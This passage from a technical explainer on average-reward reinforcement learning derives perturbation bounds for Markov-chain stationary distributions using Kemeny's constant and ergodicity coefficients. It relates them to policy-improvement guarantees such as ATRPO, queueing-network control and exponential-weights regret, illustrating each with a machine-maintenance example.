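The right-hand side is what happens when the states still have their old long-run distribution and the new policy acts for one step. It lists how much probability each state gains or loses in that step. To get d' − d we would like to divide by I − P', but that matrix has no inverse because its rows sum to zero. Adding 1d', a matrix whose rows all equal d', makes it invertible. The addition does not change the left-hand side, because the entries of d' − d sum to zero. Therefore

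d' − d = d(P' − P)Z', where Z' = (I − P' + 1d')⁻¹.

Zhang and Ross derive the identity this way. Z' is the fundamental matrix of the new chain, which John Kemeny and Laurie Snell introduced in 1960. (Dai and Gluzman print the identity with P − P' in place of P' − P. The slip does no harm, because they take absolute values in the next line.)

For a vector x whose entries sum to zero, and a chain that does not cycle, xZ' = x + xP' + xP'² + …. At every step the new policy displaces some probability, which the chain then carries onward. The total shift is the sum of what remains of these displacements. When the workshop switches from gentle to hard running, one step moves 5/6 × 0.2 = 0.167 of the probability from working to broken. Under hard running, 0.2 of any such displacement remains after each further step, so the total is 0.167 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …) = 0.167 × 1.25 = 0.208. This equals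 the fall in the share of working time from 5/6 to 5/8.

Swapping the two policies' roles gives d' − d = d'(P' − P)Z. Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott (2016), in *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains*, call this the update formula and trace the study of such changes to a paper by Schweitzer from the 1960s. Let G = Z − 1d, the group inverse of I − P. G can replace Z in the update formula because the entries of d'(P' − P) sum to zero. Multiplying G by the old policy's expected rewards r gives the bias h. Multiplying the update formula by r and adding d'(r' − r), for the change in rewards, then gives the performance-difference identity, which is Cao's formula for the difference in average reward.

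### Bounding the fundamental matrix

Nobody knows d(P' − P) in detail before trying the new policy, so the published bounds separate the size of the change from the factor by which Z' can enlarge it. They have the form

D_TV(d', d) ≤ C × E_{s from d}[ D_TV(P', P)(s) ],

where D_TV(P', P)(s) is the distance between the two policies' next-state distributions from state s. That distance is never more than the distance between their choices of action, D_TV(π', π)(s), because a different action can at most lead to an entirely different next state. Both Zhang and Ross and Dai and Gluzman therefore put the change in actions into their final bounds. They differ in the constant C.

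C can be the norm of Z', which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. This norm is 1.31 for the hard-run machine. Zhang and Ross use this norm as C for unichain MDPs in which some states may be transient.

For ergodic MDPs, the bound uses Kemeny's constant, κ, which is the expected number of steps the chain takes to first reach a target state drawn from its stationary distribution. It is the same from every starting state. If the hard-run machine starts out working, the target is the broken state with probability 3/8 and takes 1/0.3 steps to reach on average, which contributes 1.25 to κ. If the machine starts out broken, the target is the working state with probability 5/8 and takes 2 steps on average, which also contributes 1.25. If the target is the starting state, we count the steps until the chain returns to it. This case always contributes 1, so κ is 2.25 here. The constant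 in the bound is κ' − 1, or 1.25, where κ' is Kemeny's constant for the new chain.

Some authors count the time to reach the starting state as zero and call κ − 1 Kemeny's constant. *The Role of Kemeny's Constant in Properties of Markov Chains* (Hunter, 2012) describes both conventions and reports that Snell offered a prize for an intuitive explanation of why κ does not depend on the starting state. Peter Doyle won it with the following argument. The first step takes 1 unit of time, and from the new state s' the expected remaining time is κ(s') − 1, because the chain may already have arrived. Each state's expected time is therefore the average of its successors' times. A state with the largest time can lead only to states with the same time, so if every state can reach every other, all the times must be equal.

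Kemeny's constant also has a formula in terms of the eigenvalues λ of the transition matrix, leaving out the eigenvalue 1 that every chain has:

κ − 1 = Σ 1/(1−λ).

The hard-run machine's matrix has one eigenvalue besides 1, which is 0.2, and 1/(1 − 0.2) is again 1.25. In 2006, Hunter proved a bound with κ − 1 that uses the largest change in any row of the matrix instead of the average change. According to *Generalized inverses of Markovian kernels* (2012), the constant was not recognised as Kemeny's at the time.

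Dai and Gluzman use the ergodicity coefficient of the group inverse G', written τ' here. It is the largest factor by which G' can scale the L1 norm of a vector that sums to zero, and it equals half the largest L1 distance between two rows of G'. Gluzman (2022), in *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, shows that τ' is never larger than either of the other two constants. Drawing on work by Kirkland and colleagues, the thesis also shows that no smaller constant that depends only on the new chain can bound the shift for every old chain by a multiple of the L1 norm of d(P' − P).

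| Chain | τ | Norm of Z | κ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, run hard | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Machine, run gently | 1.67 | 2.11 | 1.67 |
| Star with 1,000 outer states | 2 | 3.00 | 1,999 |
| Fresh draw from 1,000 equally likely states at each step | 1 | 1 | 999 |

Abbas and colleagues use the star as one of their test cases. A chain at the hub moves to a random outer state with probability 0.5, and a chain at an outer state returns to the hub with probability 0.5.

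With two states, κ − 1 is as good as τ. With many states it can be far worse, because κ measures how long the chain takes to reach one particular state, which is slow in a large state space even when the chain mixes immediately, as in the last row. Hunter shows that κ − 1 is at least (n−1)/2 for any chain with n states. A video game or a simulated robot has so many states that a bound containing κ − 1 is useless, however quickly the process mixes. The other constants can also grow with the number of states, but only when the chain mixes slowly. Abbas and colleagues find that on a ring where the chain can move only to a neighbouring state, the constants grow at least in proportion to the number of states, since the far side takes longer to reach.

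### Mixing time and the spectral gap

Mixing time is a more familiar measure of how quickly a chain's state distribution stops depending on its starting state. *Stochastic first-order methods for average-reward Markov decision processes* (Li, Wu and Lan, 2022) defines it as the first step at which the state distribution is within L1 distance 1/2 of the stationary distribution, whatever the starting state, and takes the largest value over all policies. The threshold is 1/4 in total variation distance. The machine needs 1 step when run hard and 2 steps when run gently, so its mixing time is 2.

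A short mixing time keeps τ' small. After t_mix steps, the distributions from any two starts are each within 1/4 of the same stationary distribution, so they are at most 1/2 apart. After another t_mix steps they are at most 1/4 apart, and so on. The displaced probability shrinks in the same way, and summing over all steps gives

τ' ≤ t_mix × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2 t_mix.

The spectral gap is 1 − λ*, where λ* is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue other than the 1. It determines how fast the chain converges in the long run, and it is related to the constants by

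1/|1−λ| ≤ τ' ≤ κ' − 1 ≤ (n−1)/(1−λ*),

where λ on the left can be any of the other eigenvalues. An eigenvalue close to 1 thus forces all the constants to be large.

The reverse does not hold for eigenvalues near −1. The machine that alternates between loading and producing never converges, so its mixing time is infinite and its spectral gap is zero. But its other eigenvalue is −1, so κ − 1 is only 0.5. A displacement in this chain keeps changing sign and largely cancels itself out. Long-run frequencies are sensitive when displacements persist, and a chain that cycles quickly can fail to mix without being sensitive.

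### A slow machine

For the switch from gentle to hard running, the action-based bound is 1.25 × 5/6 ≈ 1.04. A total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no information. To see where the bound loses information, we can divide all of the machine's breakdown and repair probabilities by 100. Hard running then breaks the machine with probability 0.003 per step, gentle running breaks it with probability 0.001, and repairs succeed with probability 0.005.

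| | Ordinary machine | Slow machine |
|---|---|---|
| κ' − 1 under hard running | 1.25 | 125 |
| Largest κ − 1 under any policy | 1.67 | 167 |
| Average change in actions | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Average change in transitions | 0.167 | 0.00167 |
| Bound from the change in actions | 1.04 | 104 |
| Bound from the change in transitions | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| True shift | 0.208 | 0.208 |

Both machines have the same stationary distributions and the same gain of 0.417 in average reward. The advantage of running hard is still 2/3, because a breakdown is a hundredth as likely but loses a hundred times as much reward. However, the bound based on actions is a hundred times larger for the slow machine. Zhang and Ross state their bound with κ*, the largest κ under any policy, and base their average-reward improvement theorem on it. With κ*, the bound is 139 for the slow machine and 1.39 for the other.

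The bound based on transitions is exact for both machines. Displaced probability persists a hundred times longer in the slow chain, but running the machine hard displaces only a hundredth as much per step. Counting changed actions doesn't measure how much probability each change displaces.

The slow machine is in effect the ordinary one with time steps a hundredth as long. Making a controller act every hundredth of a second instead of every second therefore weakens the action-based guarantee about a hundredfold, even if the controlled system behaves as before.

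A simple correction is available if something is known about the transitions. Let η be the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two actions in the same state. Then D_TV(P', P)(s) ≤ η D_TV(π', π)(s), and

D_TV(d', d) ≤ (κ' − 1) × η × E_{s from d}[ D_TV(π', π)(s) ].

Here η is 0.2 for the ordinary machine and 0.002 for the slow one, and the bound is 0.208 in both cases. Estimating η requires some recorded steps in which each action was taken. The correction leaves the bound unchanged for a language model, because two different tokens always lead to different states, so η is 1.

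### Slow mixing with powerful actions

In some chains, a tiny change of policy causes a large shift in long-run state frequencies. Suppose an operator looks after two machines. The good one earns 1 per step while the operator is there, and the bad one earns 0. An operator who chooses to stay is called away to the other machine with probability 0.001, and one who chooses to walk over always gets there.

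Under the policy "always stay", the operator spends half the time at each machine. If the operator instead walks away from the bad machine one time in 500 and otherwise behaves as before, the probability of leaving it rises from 0.001 to about 0.003. The share of time at the good machine therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which raises the average reward.

The average change in actions is 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, but κ' − 1 is 250, so the bound is 0.250. The true shift is also 0.250, to three decimal places. The action-based bound is almost exact because η is 0.999, so no general bound in terms of κ' and the change in actions can have a much smaller constant. In this chain, an update limited to a 0.2 percent change in one state can be too large for the surrogate to be reliable.

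### Why a single constant is too coarse

Most large systems contain some parts that mix slowly and others that mix quickly. Suppose the operator moves the original machine between two sites with probability 0.001 at each step, regardless of its state, and the site doesn't affect breakdowns or repairs. Switching from gentle to hard running still shifts the state distribution by 0.208, but κ' − 1 rises from 1.25 to 502.5 because the chain takes so long to change sites. Even the bound based on transitions is then 83.7.

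Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014), in *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains*, argue that no bound with a single constant can capture such differences. They give each transition its own sensitivity. Suppose we raise the probability of jumping from state i to state j and lower the probability of staying in i by the same amount. The largest relative change in any long-run frequency, per unit of added probability, lies between half of the following quantity and the whole of it:

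1 / Pr( the chain reaches j before it returns to i, starting from i ).

A new route from i to j changes the long-run state frequencies most if the chain rarely got from i to j before. For the gently run machine at one site, the sensitivity is about 10 for the breakdown transition and about 830 for moving a working machine to the other site. A policy that changes only how hard the machine is run affects only the first kind of transition, so the second sensitivity can safely be ignored. Thiede and colleagues give an example from statistical physics in which all eight of the standard constants they tested grow exponentially as the temperature falls, while many of the individual sensitivities stay bounded.

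Changes in different states can also cancel. If the gently run ordinary machine becomes the slow one, its breakdown and repair probabilities all fall by 99 percent, but its stationary distribution stays the same. The vector d(P' − P) is zero because arrivals to the broken state and departures from it fall by the same amount. But the row-by-row average of the changes is 0.165, and multiplying it by κ' − 1 = 167 gives a bound of 27.5, even though the actual shift is zero. Abbas and colleagues point out this weakness and prove that the relative error of a bound equal to a constant times the change generally does not vanish as the change goes to zero.

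Their alternative uses the old chain's group inverse and keeps the direction of the change. In L1 terms,

‖d' − d‖ ≤ ‖d(P' − P)G‖ / ( 1 − ‖(P' − P)G‖ ),

provided that the norm in the denominator is below 1. The relative error of this bound does go to zero for small changes. If the workshop runs the ordinary machine hard one time in ten, the true shift in total variation distance is 0.0269. The alternative bound gives 0.0298, and the action-based bound with κ' gives 0.134. But the alternative requires the whole matrix G and an estimate of how the new actions change the transitions, which is feasible only for small models.

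### Estimating the constants from one run

A long enough run of an ergodic chain visits every state many times, so for a small chain one can count transitions, estimate the transition matrix and compute any of the constants. Kemeny's constant κ can also be estimated without the matrix. One records the state at a random time in the log, moves to a much later time and counts the steps until that state next appears. The average of many such counts estimates κ. This fails in a large problem because the same state may never appear twice. Estimating τ or the norm of Z is no easier, since it requires comparing or searching over all starting states.

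A short log can also be badly misleading. In 100 steps of "always stay", the operator with two machines has a 90 percent chance of never leaving the first one, and such a log gives no sign that κ is in the hundreds. The more slowly a chain mixes, the longer the log must be for the slow mixing to show.

The logged data also come from the old policy's chain, while the bounds above, except the one that uses G, contain a constant of the new policy or the largest constant under any policy. Li and colleagues learn from a single run, but they assume that every policy's mixing time is below a finite limit. Many regret proofs rely on a similar assumption. Zhang and Ross leave the size of each update as a setting to tune, and suggest using knowledge of the application to judge how fast the chain mixes.

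### Discounting as a random restart

The discounted bounds in terms of 1/(1−γ) turn out to be a special case of the same argument. Take any chain and, at each step, let it continue as usual with probability γ. With probability 1−γ, put it back in a state drawn from the starting distribution μ. The new transition matrix is

P_γ = γP + (1−γ)1μ.

The stationary distribution of this restarted chain is the discounted occupancy d_γ of the original one. Dai and Gluzman prove this by summing the series for d_γ. It also follows from the flow equation d_γ = (1−γ)μ + γd_γP, which is equivalent to d_γ = d_γP_γ. At γ = 0.9, the restarted gentle machine goes from working to broken with probability 0.09 and from broken to working with probability 0.55. Its long-run share of working time is therefore 0.55/0.64 = 0.859, which equals the discounted share found earlier.

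Gluzman's thesis calls P_γ the Google matrix because Google's original method of ranking web pages uses a matrix of this form. Google's matrix describes an imaginary reader who follows links and occasionally jumps to a random page.

When the policy changes, the restart terms cancel, and the perturbation identity becomes

d'_γ − d_γ = γ d_γ(P' − P)Z'_γ.

Restarting multiplies every eigenvalue by γ except the eigenvalue 1. For a two-state chain, the shift is therefore γ/(1−γλ') times the average change in transitions, where λ' is the new chain's other eigenvalue. The bound in Achiam and colleagues has the factor γ/(1−γ) instead.

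| γ | γ/(1−γ) | Hard-run machine | Slow machine, run hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.10 | 8.40 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.23 | 55.2 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 1.25 | 111 |
| Average reward | infinite | 1.25 | 125 |

The older constant comes from the matrix (I − γP')⁻¹, which lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state from each starting state. Every row sums to 1/(1−γ), so the matrix's norm depends only on γ. The ergodicity coefficient measures how much the rows differ. At γ = 0.9, the hard-run machine works for 6.71 discounted steps if it starts working and 5.49 if it starts broken. Only the difference of 1.22 affects the shift, but the older bound uses the whole row sum, 10.

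Dai and Gluzman also give a bound on the coefficient that doesn't require eigenvalues. Suppose that, from any state, the probability of being in each state s exactly ℓ steps later is at least δμ(s). Then the coefficient is at most 2ℓ/(1 − γ + γ^ℓ δ). The workshop always starts with a working machine, and even a broken one works again after one step with probability 0.5, so ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.5. The bound is 3.64 at γ = 0.9 and rises to 4 as γ approaches 1. This is about three times the true value, but calculating it requires only the repair rate.

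Restarting a chain can raise Kemeny's constant, although Hunter's survey states that it never does. For the machine that alternates between loading and producing, restarting with γ = 0.9 raises κ − 1 from 0.5 to 0.526, because it interrupts the alternation that made displacements cancel. The survey's claim does hold for the workshop machine, whose other eigenvalue is positive.

The improvement over 1/(1−γ) disappears if the chain has two recurrent classes, as in the workshop where a machine can be wrecked beyond repair. A second eigenvalue then equals 1, and restarting turns it into γ, so the coefficient is exactly 1/(1−γ). Restarting still keeps the bound finite for every γ below 1, because it returns a wrecked machine to working order.

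A small discount factor can also hide a shift that matters in the long run. When the workshop switches to hard running, the slow machine's long-run share of working time falls from 0.833 to 0.625. At γ = 0.9, its discounted share falls only from 0.991 to 0.975, because the restarted chain rarely runs long enough for the machine to break down.

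## Guaranteed improvement of the average reward

The surrogate for the average reward is wrong only to the extent that the two policies spend different long-run shares of time in each state, and the perturbation bound limits that difference. Together they give an improvement guarantee with no discount factor in it. Let m now be the largest size, over all states, of the new policy's expected average-reward advantage. The surrogate's error is at most 2m × D_TV(d', d). Zhang and Ross bound this distance using κ*, the largest Kemeny's constant under any policy, which gives their Theorem 1 for ergodic MDPs:

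ρ(π') − ρ(π) ≥ E[ Ā_π(s, a) ] − 2(κ* − 1) m × E_{s from d_π}[ D_TV(π', π)(s) ],

where the first average takes states from d_π and actions from π'. The theorem also has an upper side, with a plus sign before the penalty, which can limit how far an update raises an average cost.

The right-hand side is zero at π' = π, so a learner that always picks the policy with the highest lower bound never lowers the average reward. The argument is the same as for discounted rewards. The guarantee requires exact advantages and a known κ*.

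### A bound that covers high discount factors

Dai and Gluzman prove one bound for both criteria. It uses the ergodicity coefficient of the randomly restarted chain under the new policy, written τ'_γ here:

(1−γ)( J(π') − J(π) ) ≥ E[ A_π(s, a) ] − 2γ τ'_γ m_γ × E_{s from d_π}[ D_TV(π', π)(s) ].

Here d_π is the discounted occupancy and m_γ is the discounted counterpart of m. This bound has τ'_γ in place of the 1/(1−γ) in the bound of Achiam and colleagues. As γ approaches 1, τ'_γ tends to the coefficient of the original chain, and the inequality becomes a bound on the average reward that is at least as tight as Theorem 1.

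The difference is large at the discount factors that practitioners use. For the workshop machine, starting from "always gentle", these are the shares of hard running that each bound certifies as an improvement:

| γ | Achiam and colleagues | Dai and Gluzman |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | below 0.056 | below 0.395 |
| 0.99 | below 0.0051 | below 0.339 |
| 0.999 | below 0.0005 | below 0.334 |
| Average reward | none | below 0.333 |

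### The machine under the average reward

Suppose the operator runs the working machine hard with probability θ and gently otherwise. The surrogate predicts a gain of 5/6 × 2/3 × θ = 0.556θ. The largest Kemeny's constant belongs to the gentle policy, so κ* − 1 is 5/3, and m is 2θ/3. The policies differ by θ in the working state, where the old policy spends 5/6 of its time. Theorem 1 therefore guarantees a gain of at least

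0.556θ − 1.852θ²,

which is positive for θ below 0.3 and largest at θ = 0.15. The table compares this with the refinement, and with a version of the refinement that also uses the correction η = 0.2, the most that a change of action can alter the next-state distribution.

| Bound | Certified θ | Best θ | Guaranteed gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | below 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.042 | 0.079 |
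| Dai and Gluzman | below 0.33 | 0.162 | 0.044 | 0.086 |
| The same, with η | any | 1 | 0.278 | 0.417 |

The best policy is θ = 1, but neither published bound guarantees that switching directly to it improves the average reward. Knowing that hard running raises the probability of a breakdown by only 0.2 is enough to guarantee this improvement.

Without that knowledge, the workshop has to repeat the update. Each update under Theorem 1 adds another 15 percentage points of hard running, so the workshop reaches "always hard" at the seventh update. The discounted average-distance bound needed 36 updates even at γ = 0.9. For the slow machine, whose breakdown and repair probabilities are a hundred times smaller, Theorem 1 guarantees improvement only for θ below 0.003, and the workshop needs 667 updates.

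Zhang and Ross's printed theorem uses the average absolute value of the new policy's advantages instead of m. This is at least as large as the absolute value of their average, so the theorem is still true, and the first update from "always gentle" is the same. But once the old policy randomises, the average absolute value no longer goes to zero as π' approaches π, so the penalty no longer shrinks with the square of the step. With the printed constant, the second update reaches 18.2 percent and the process then stalls just below 18.4 percent. Their Lemma 2 uses m, which avoids the problem.

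### Average-reward TRPO

Zhang and Ross call the constant in the penalty impractical to calculate in large problems. Their practical algorithm, average-reward TRPO (ATRPO), takes the same policy step as TRPO, with a fixed limit δ on the average KL divergence. The changes are in the critic, the network that estimates values, and in the advantages computed from it:

- The program estimates the average reward ρ̂ as the mean reward in the latest batch of data.
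- The critic learns the bias h instead of the discounted value. Its simplest target for a state is r − ρ̂ + h(s').
- The one-step advantage estimate is r − ρ̂ + h(s') − h(s).

This algorithm differs from ordinary TRPO with γ = 1 because it subtracts ρ̂. With the gentle machine's exact bias, a hard step that leaves the machine working has an estimated advantage of 2 − 0.833 = 1.167, and one that breaks it has an estimated advantage of 1.167 − 1.667 = −0.5. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, these average to the correct advantage of 2/3.

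In practice, ATRPO adds up the one-step estimates over later steps, multiplying the weight by 0.95 at each step. If the critic is exact, this weighting causes no bias. Otherwise, the algorithm depends on its critic to account for effects that take much more than 20 steps to appear.

As in TRPO, a fixed δ replaces the improvement guarantee with a limit on the loss, which is Proposition 3:

ρ(π') − ρ(π) ≥ −(κ' − 1) m √(2δ),

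with κ' for the new policy. For a given m, the possible loss grows in proportion to κ' − 1 and to the square root of δ. How serious this is depends on the chain. Take a machine that the operator runs hard half the time, and set δ = 0.01. The exact update again raises the share of hard running to 58.3 percent.

| | Ordinary machine | Slow machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward before the update | 1.071 | 1.071 |
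| True gain | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Largest loss that Proposition 3 allows | 0.009 | 0.94 |
| Gain that Theorem 1 guarantees | 0.025 | none |

For the ordinary machine, the usual δ is small enough for Theorem 1 to certify the update, whereas the discounted bounds at γ = 0.99 fell far short of certifying it. For the slow machine, Theorem 1 would require δ to be below about 0.000013.

### Experiments with simulated robots

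Zhang and Ross compared ATRPO with discounted TRPO on three MuJoCo tasks, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, in which a simulated robot should run as fast as possible without falling. They trained each method for 10 million steps with 10 random seeds. Every 100,000 steps, they ran the current policy 10 times without exploration and recorded the undiscounted reward until the robot fell or the time limit passed.

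An average-reward method needs a continuing process, so during training a robot that fell received a penalty of 100 and resumed from a random starting state. Evaluation did not include this penalty.

On HalfCheetah, the simplest task, TRPO with its best discount factor did as well as ATRPO. On Ant and Humanoid, ATRPO did much better. On Humanoid, it earned 50.1 percent more reward than the best discounted TRPO when runs were limited to 1,000 steps, and 913 percent more when the limit was 10,000.

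The second figure mainly reflects falls. In ten long runs of the trained Humanoid, the robot never fell in 10,000 steps under the ATRPO policy. Under the TRPO policy, it lasted 883 steps on average, with a median of 452.5 and a maximum of 4,806. In TRPO's best run, the robot at first ran slightly faster than it did with ATRPO, but its speed was erratic and it fell after about 5,000 steps.

Raising TRPO's discount factor did not close its gap with ATRPO. TRPO did best with a factor of 0.99 on HalfCheetah and Ant and 0.95 on Humanoid, although in theory a factor closer to 1 should suit long runs better. The restart scheme does not seem to explain the gap either, since TRPO performed about equally well with and without it. ATRPO's results changed little with the penalty for a fall, except on Humanoid, where penalties of 200 and 500 lowered its performance but it still beat TRPO.

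These results support training on the criterion used for evaluation. They do not test Theorem 1, because the researchers used δ = 0.01 on every task and never computed κ. The theorem also assumes finitely many states, whereas a robot's positions and speeds vary continuously.

### Later deep-learning methods

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, list three further groups that built average-reward versions of popular algorithms between 2021 and 2024 and reported better results than with discounting. In their own study, they kept the discount factor and examined the problems a high one causes. On most of their 15 MuJoCo tasks, four standard algorithms did worse with γ = 0.999 than with 0.99. On Humanoid with restarts after falls, raising γ to 0.999 removed between 42 and 75 percent of the algorithms' advantage over random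 actions. Adding 100 to every reward, which does not change the best policy in a continuing task, hurt performance even more.

Both problems arise because the part of the discounted value common to every state, ρ/(1−γ), becomes far larger than the bias as γ approaches 1. For the gentle machine at γ = 0.999, the common part is 833, while a breakdown changes the value by only 1.67. A 1 percent error in the network's value estimate can hide that change.

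Like ATRPO, reward centering subtracts an estimate of ρ from each reward, but it keeps the discount factor. The subtraction removes most of the common part. Centering improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm that Wan and colleagues tried. For soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience and adds an entropy bonus, the mean improvement across 15 MuJoCo tasks was 158 percent, but nearly all of that came from one swimming task. The mean over the other 14 was 7 percent. Performance still fell as γ approached 1, though less sharply than without centering.

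Restarts mattered as much as the criterion. In five tasks where the robot never restarted, most algorithms learned poorly. Restarting at random with probability 0.01 or less per step often helped a great deal, because it freed stuck robots and kept them in a smaller part of the state space.

The penalty for a restart changes what a robot learns. With a penalty of 10 per fall, SAC trained on the continuing Humanoid task earned 8.01 per step and fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps. When trained on separate episodes, it earned 6.16 and fell 1.4 times. The continuing policy has the higher average reward, but anyone who cares about falls would have to set a larger penalty. In another test, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut the number of falls from 215 to 2 and hardly changed the reward before subtracting the penalty.

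Estimating ρ is harder when the data come from older policies, because the mean of the stored rewards is not the current policy's average reward. Many methods therefore use the temporal-difference error to adjust the estimate. Wan and colleagues found this more effective than a moving average of rewards, although the moving average also helped. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses the moving average and reports that it can work as well.

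The temporal-difference error can mean either the gap between a prediction and its target, or the change that an update makes to the prediction, divided by the learning rate. The two are equal when values are stored in a table, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) shows that they differ in neural networks. In its tests on the Atari game Breakout, the difference was greater with 6.7 million parameters than with 0.4 million. Using one error rather than the other to update ρ̂ can therefore affect how well a program learns. ATRPO avoids the choice by averaging fresh rewards.

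The theory of learning the critic is also less developed than in the discounted case. One discounted Bellman update shrinks the largest error in the values by a factor of γ. Without discounting, an error that is equal in every state does not shrink, and *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) points out that the update is not a contraction in any norm. Existing convergence results have caveats, such as assumptions that rule out a simple table of values. Theorem 1 assumes exact advantages, so these gaps are a problem in addition to the unknown κ.

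### Queues without a length limit

In a queueing network, both constants in Theorem 1 can be infinite. The number of waiting jobs has no limit, so there are infinitely many states, and the cost grows with the queue. Some policies have no stationary distribution. Suppose a job arrives with probability 0.3 per step and a server finishes one with probability 0.31. The average number of jobs is then 30. If a change of policy lowers the probability of finishing a job to 0.29, the queue grows without limit and the average cost is infinite.

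Dai and Gluzman (2020), in *Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the finite constants with a drift condition on the old policy. It requires a function W(s) ≥ 1, a number b below 1, a constant c and a finite set C of states such that

E[ W(s') | s ] ≤ b W(s), plus c if s is in C.

Outside C, W shrinks by a fixed proportion on average at every step, so the process tends to return to short queues. If the server in the example finishes a job with probability 0.5, then W = 1.29^(number of jobs) satisfies the condition with b = 0.975 and C containing only the empty queue.

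The proof measures everything relative to W, so that changes in rare, very long queues cannot dominate. Let U = (P' − P)Z, with Z from the old policy, and let D be the largest row sum of |U| after multiplying each entry by W of its column's state and dividing by W of its row's state. The update formula for stationary distributions rearranges to

d' = d(I + U + U² + …),

and the series converges if D is below 1. A small enough update to a stable policy therefore gives another stable policy. For a cost c(s) no larger than W(s), with long-run average ρ_c, the theorem is

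ρ_c(π') − ρ_c(π) ≤ E[ Ā_c(s, a) ] + D²/(1−D) × max_s( |c(s) − ρ_c(π)| / W(s) ) × E_{s from d_π}[ W(s) ].

The first term, the surrogate for the cost, is at most proportional to D, while the penalty shrinks with D². A small enough step that lowers the surrogate must therefore lower the cost. D is small if the probability ratio is close to 1 in every state. Dai and Gluzman use this to motivate PPO's clipping, although clipping does not guarantee that the ratio stays close to 1. Gluzman later extended the refined bound with the ergodicity coefficient to infinite state spaces and to processes whose steps vary in length.

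Both the theory and the algorithm require a stable initial policy. In larger queueing networks, a randomly initialised neural network may let the queues grow without limit. Dai and Gluzman therefore first train it to imitate a rule that keeps the queueing network stable whenever any policy can. The rule gives each waiting class of jobs priority with a probability proportional to the length of its queue.

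The first test of PPO used a network with two servers and three classes of jobs, small enough to compute the optimal policy. In five of six load settings, the average number of jobs under PPO was within 1 percent of the optimum. With both servers busy 90 percent of the time, PPO averaged 16.5 jobs, compared with 15.2 for the optimal policy and 15.6 for the robust fluid policy, a leading heuristic.

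The cause was noise in the estimated bias function, which arose because busy queues take a long time to empty. Dai and Gluzman reintroduced a discount factor of 0.998, which reduced the noise but added some systematic error to the estimates. They also used the known transition probabilities to cancel part of the randomness. With both changes, the average fell to 15.4 jobs with about a tenth of the data per update. Discounting alone did not bring the average close to the optimum.

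In six larger networks, with 6 to 21 classes of jobs and every server busy 90 percent of the time, PPO with both techniques resulted in 3 to 13 percent fewer jobs waiting or in service than the robust fluid policy. The researchers chose the discount factor by experiment and left open the question of how to set it from a network's load and size.

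## Bounding the distance from the best policy

The improvement bounds above average over the old policy's states and subtract a penalty for the difference between the two policies' states. The identity also has a use that needs no such penalty. Let the new policy be an optimal policy π*, with stationary distribution d*, and let π_k be the learner's policy at update k, with relative action values Q̄_k. Then

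ρ(π*) − ρ(π_k) = Σ_s d*(s) Σ_a [ π*(a | s) − π_k(a | s) ] Q̄_k(s, a).

Nobody knows d*, but it is the same for every k. Adding up over K updates and changing the order of the sums gives

Summed over the policies π_1, …, π_K, the gap in average reward from the best policy π* is Σ_k [ ρ(π*) − ρ(π_k) ] = Σ_s d*(s) R_K(s), where R_K(s) = Σ_k Σ_a [ π*(a | s) − π_k(a | s) ] Q̄_k(s, a). Here ρ is the average reward, d* is the stationary distribution of π*, and Q̄_k is the differential action-value function of π_k.

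R_K(s) is the regret of a separate online-learning problem in state s. In each round, a learner chooses probabilities for the actions and then sees a payoff for each action. The regret is how much more the fixed choice π*(· | s) would have earned than the learner did. The payoffs in one state change whenever the policy changes in other states, but some online-learning algorithms limit the regret for any sequence of payoffs. If the regret is at most R in every state, the total shortfall is at most R, whatever d* is. Kemeny's constant, which limits the certified step in Zhang and Ross's theorem, does not appear in this bound.

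### Exponential weights in every state

The standard algorithm multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with its value:

π_{k+1}(a | s) = π_k(a | s) exp( βQ̄_k(s, a) ) / Z_k(s).

Here β is the step size and Z_k(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In each state, the update maximises β times the expected action value, minus the KL divergence from π_k. It is therefore a form of mirror descent, and for policies stored in a table it is also the natural policy gradient. As β grows, it approaches the greedy update of policy iteration.

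To bound the regret, take logarithms of the update and average over the actions of π*. With D_k(s) for the KL divergence of π* from π_k in state s, this gives

D_k(s) − D_{k+1}(s) = β Σ_a π*(a | s) Q̄_k(s, a) − ln Z_k(s).

Let M be the largest difference between the values of two actions in the same state. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, gives

ln Z_k(s) ≤ β Σ_a π_k(a | s) Q̄_k(s, a) + β²M²/8.

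Combining the two lines bounds the regret of round k by [ D_k(s) − D_{k+1}(s) ]/β + βM²/8. The divergences telescope over the rounds. If the first policy gives n actions equal probability, D_1(s) is at most ln n, so

R_K(s) ≤ (ln n)/β + βKM²/8.

The best step size is β = √(8 ln n / K)/M, which makes the right-hand side M√(K ln n / 2). Murthy, Maguluri and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of NPG in Countable State-Space Average-Cost RL*, use this bound in each state. Dividing by K gives the convergence rate:

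(1/K) Σ_k [ ρ(π*) − ρ(π_k) ] ≤ M √( ln n / (2K) ).

For the workshop machine, M is 2/3. The workshop must start from a policy that sometimes runs the machine hard, because multiplying a zero probability leaves it at zero. Suppose it starts with even odds and makes 100 policies in this way, with β = 0.353. The second policy runs the machine hard 55 percent of the time and the tenth 85 percent. The general bound on the average shortfall is 0.039. Under the best policy, the workshop has a choice to make only 5/8 of the time, and taking this into account lowers the bound to 0.025. The actual average shortfall is 0.013.

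The slow machine goes through exactly the same sequence of policies as the ordinary machine, because running it hard has the same advantage on both. Under Zhang and Ross's theorem, the slow machine needs about a hundred times as many updates.

### Faster rates with exact values

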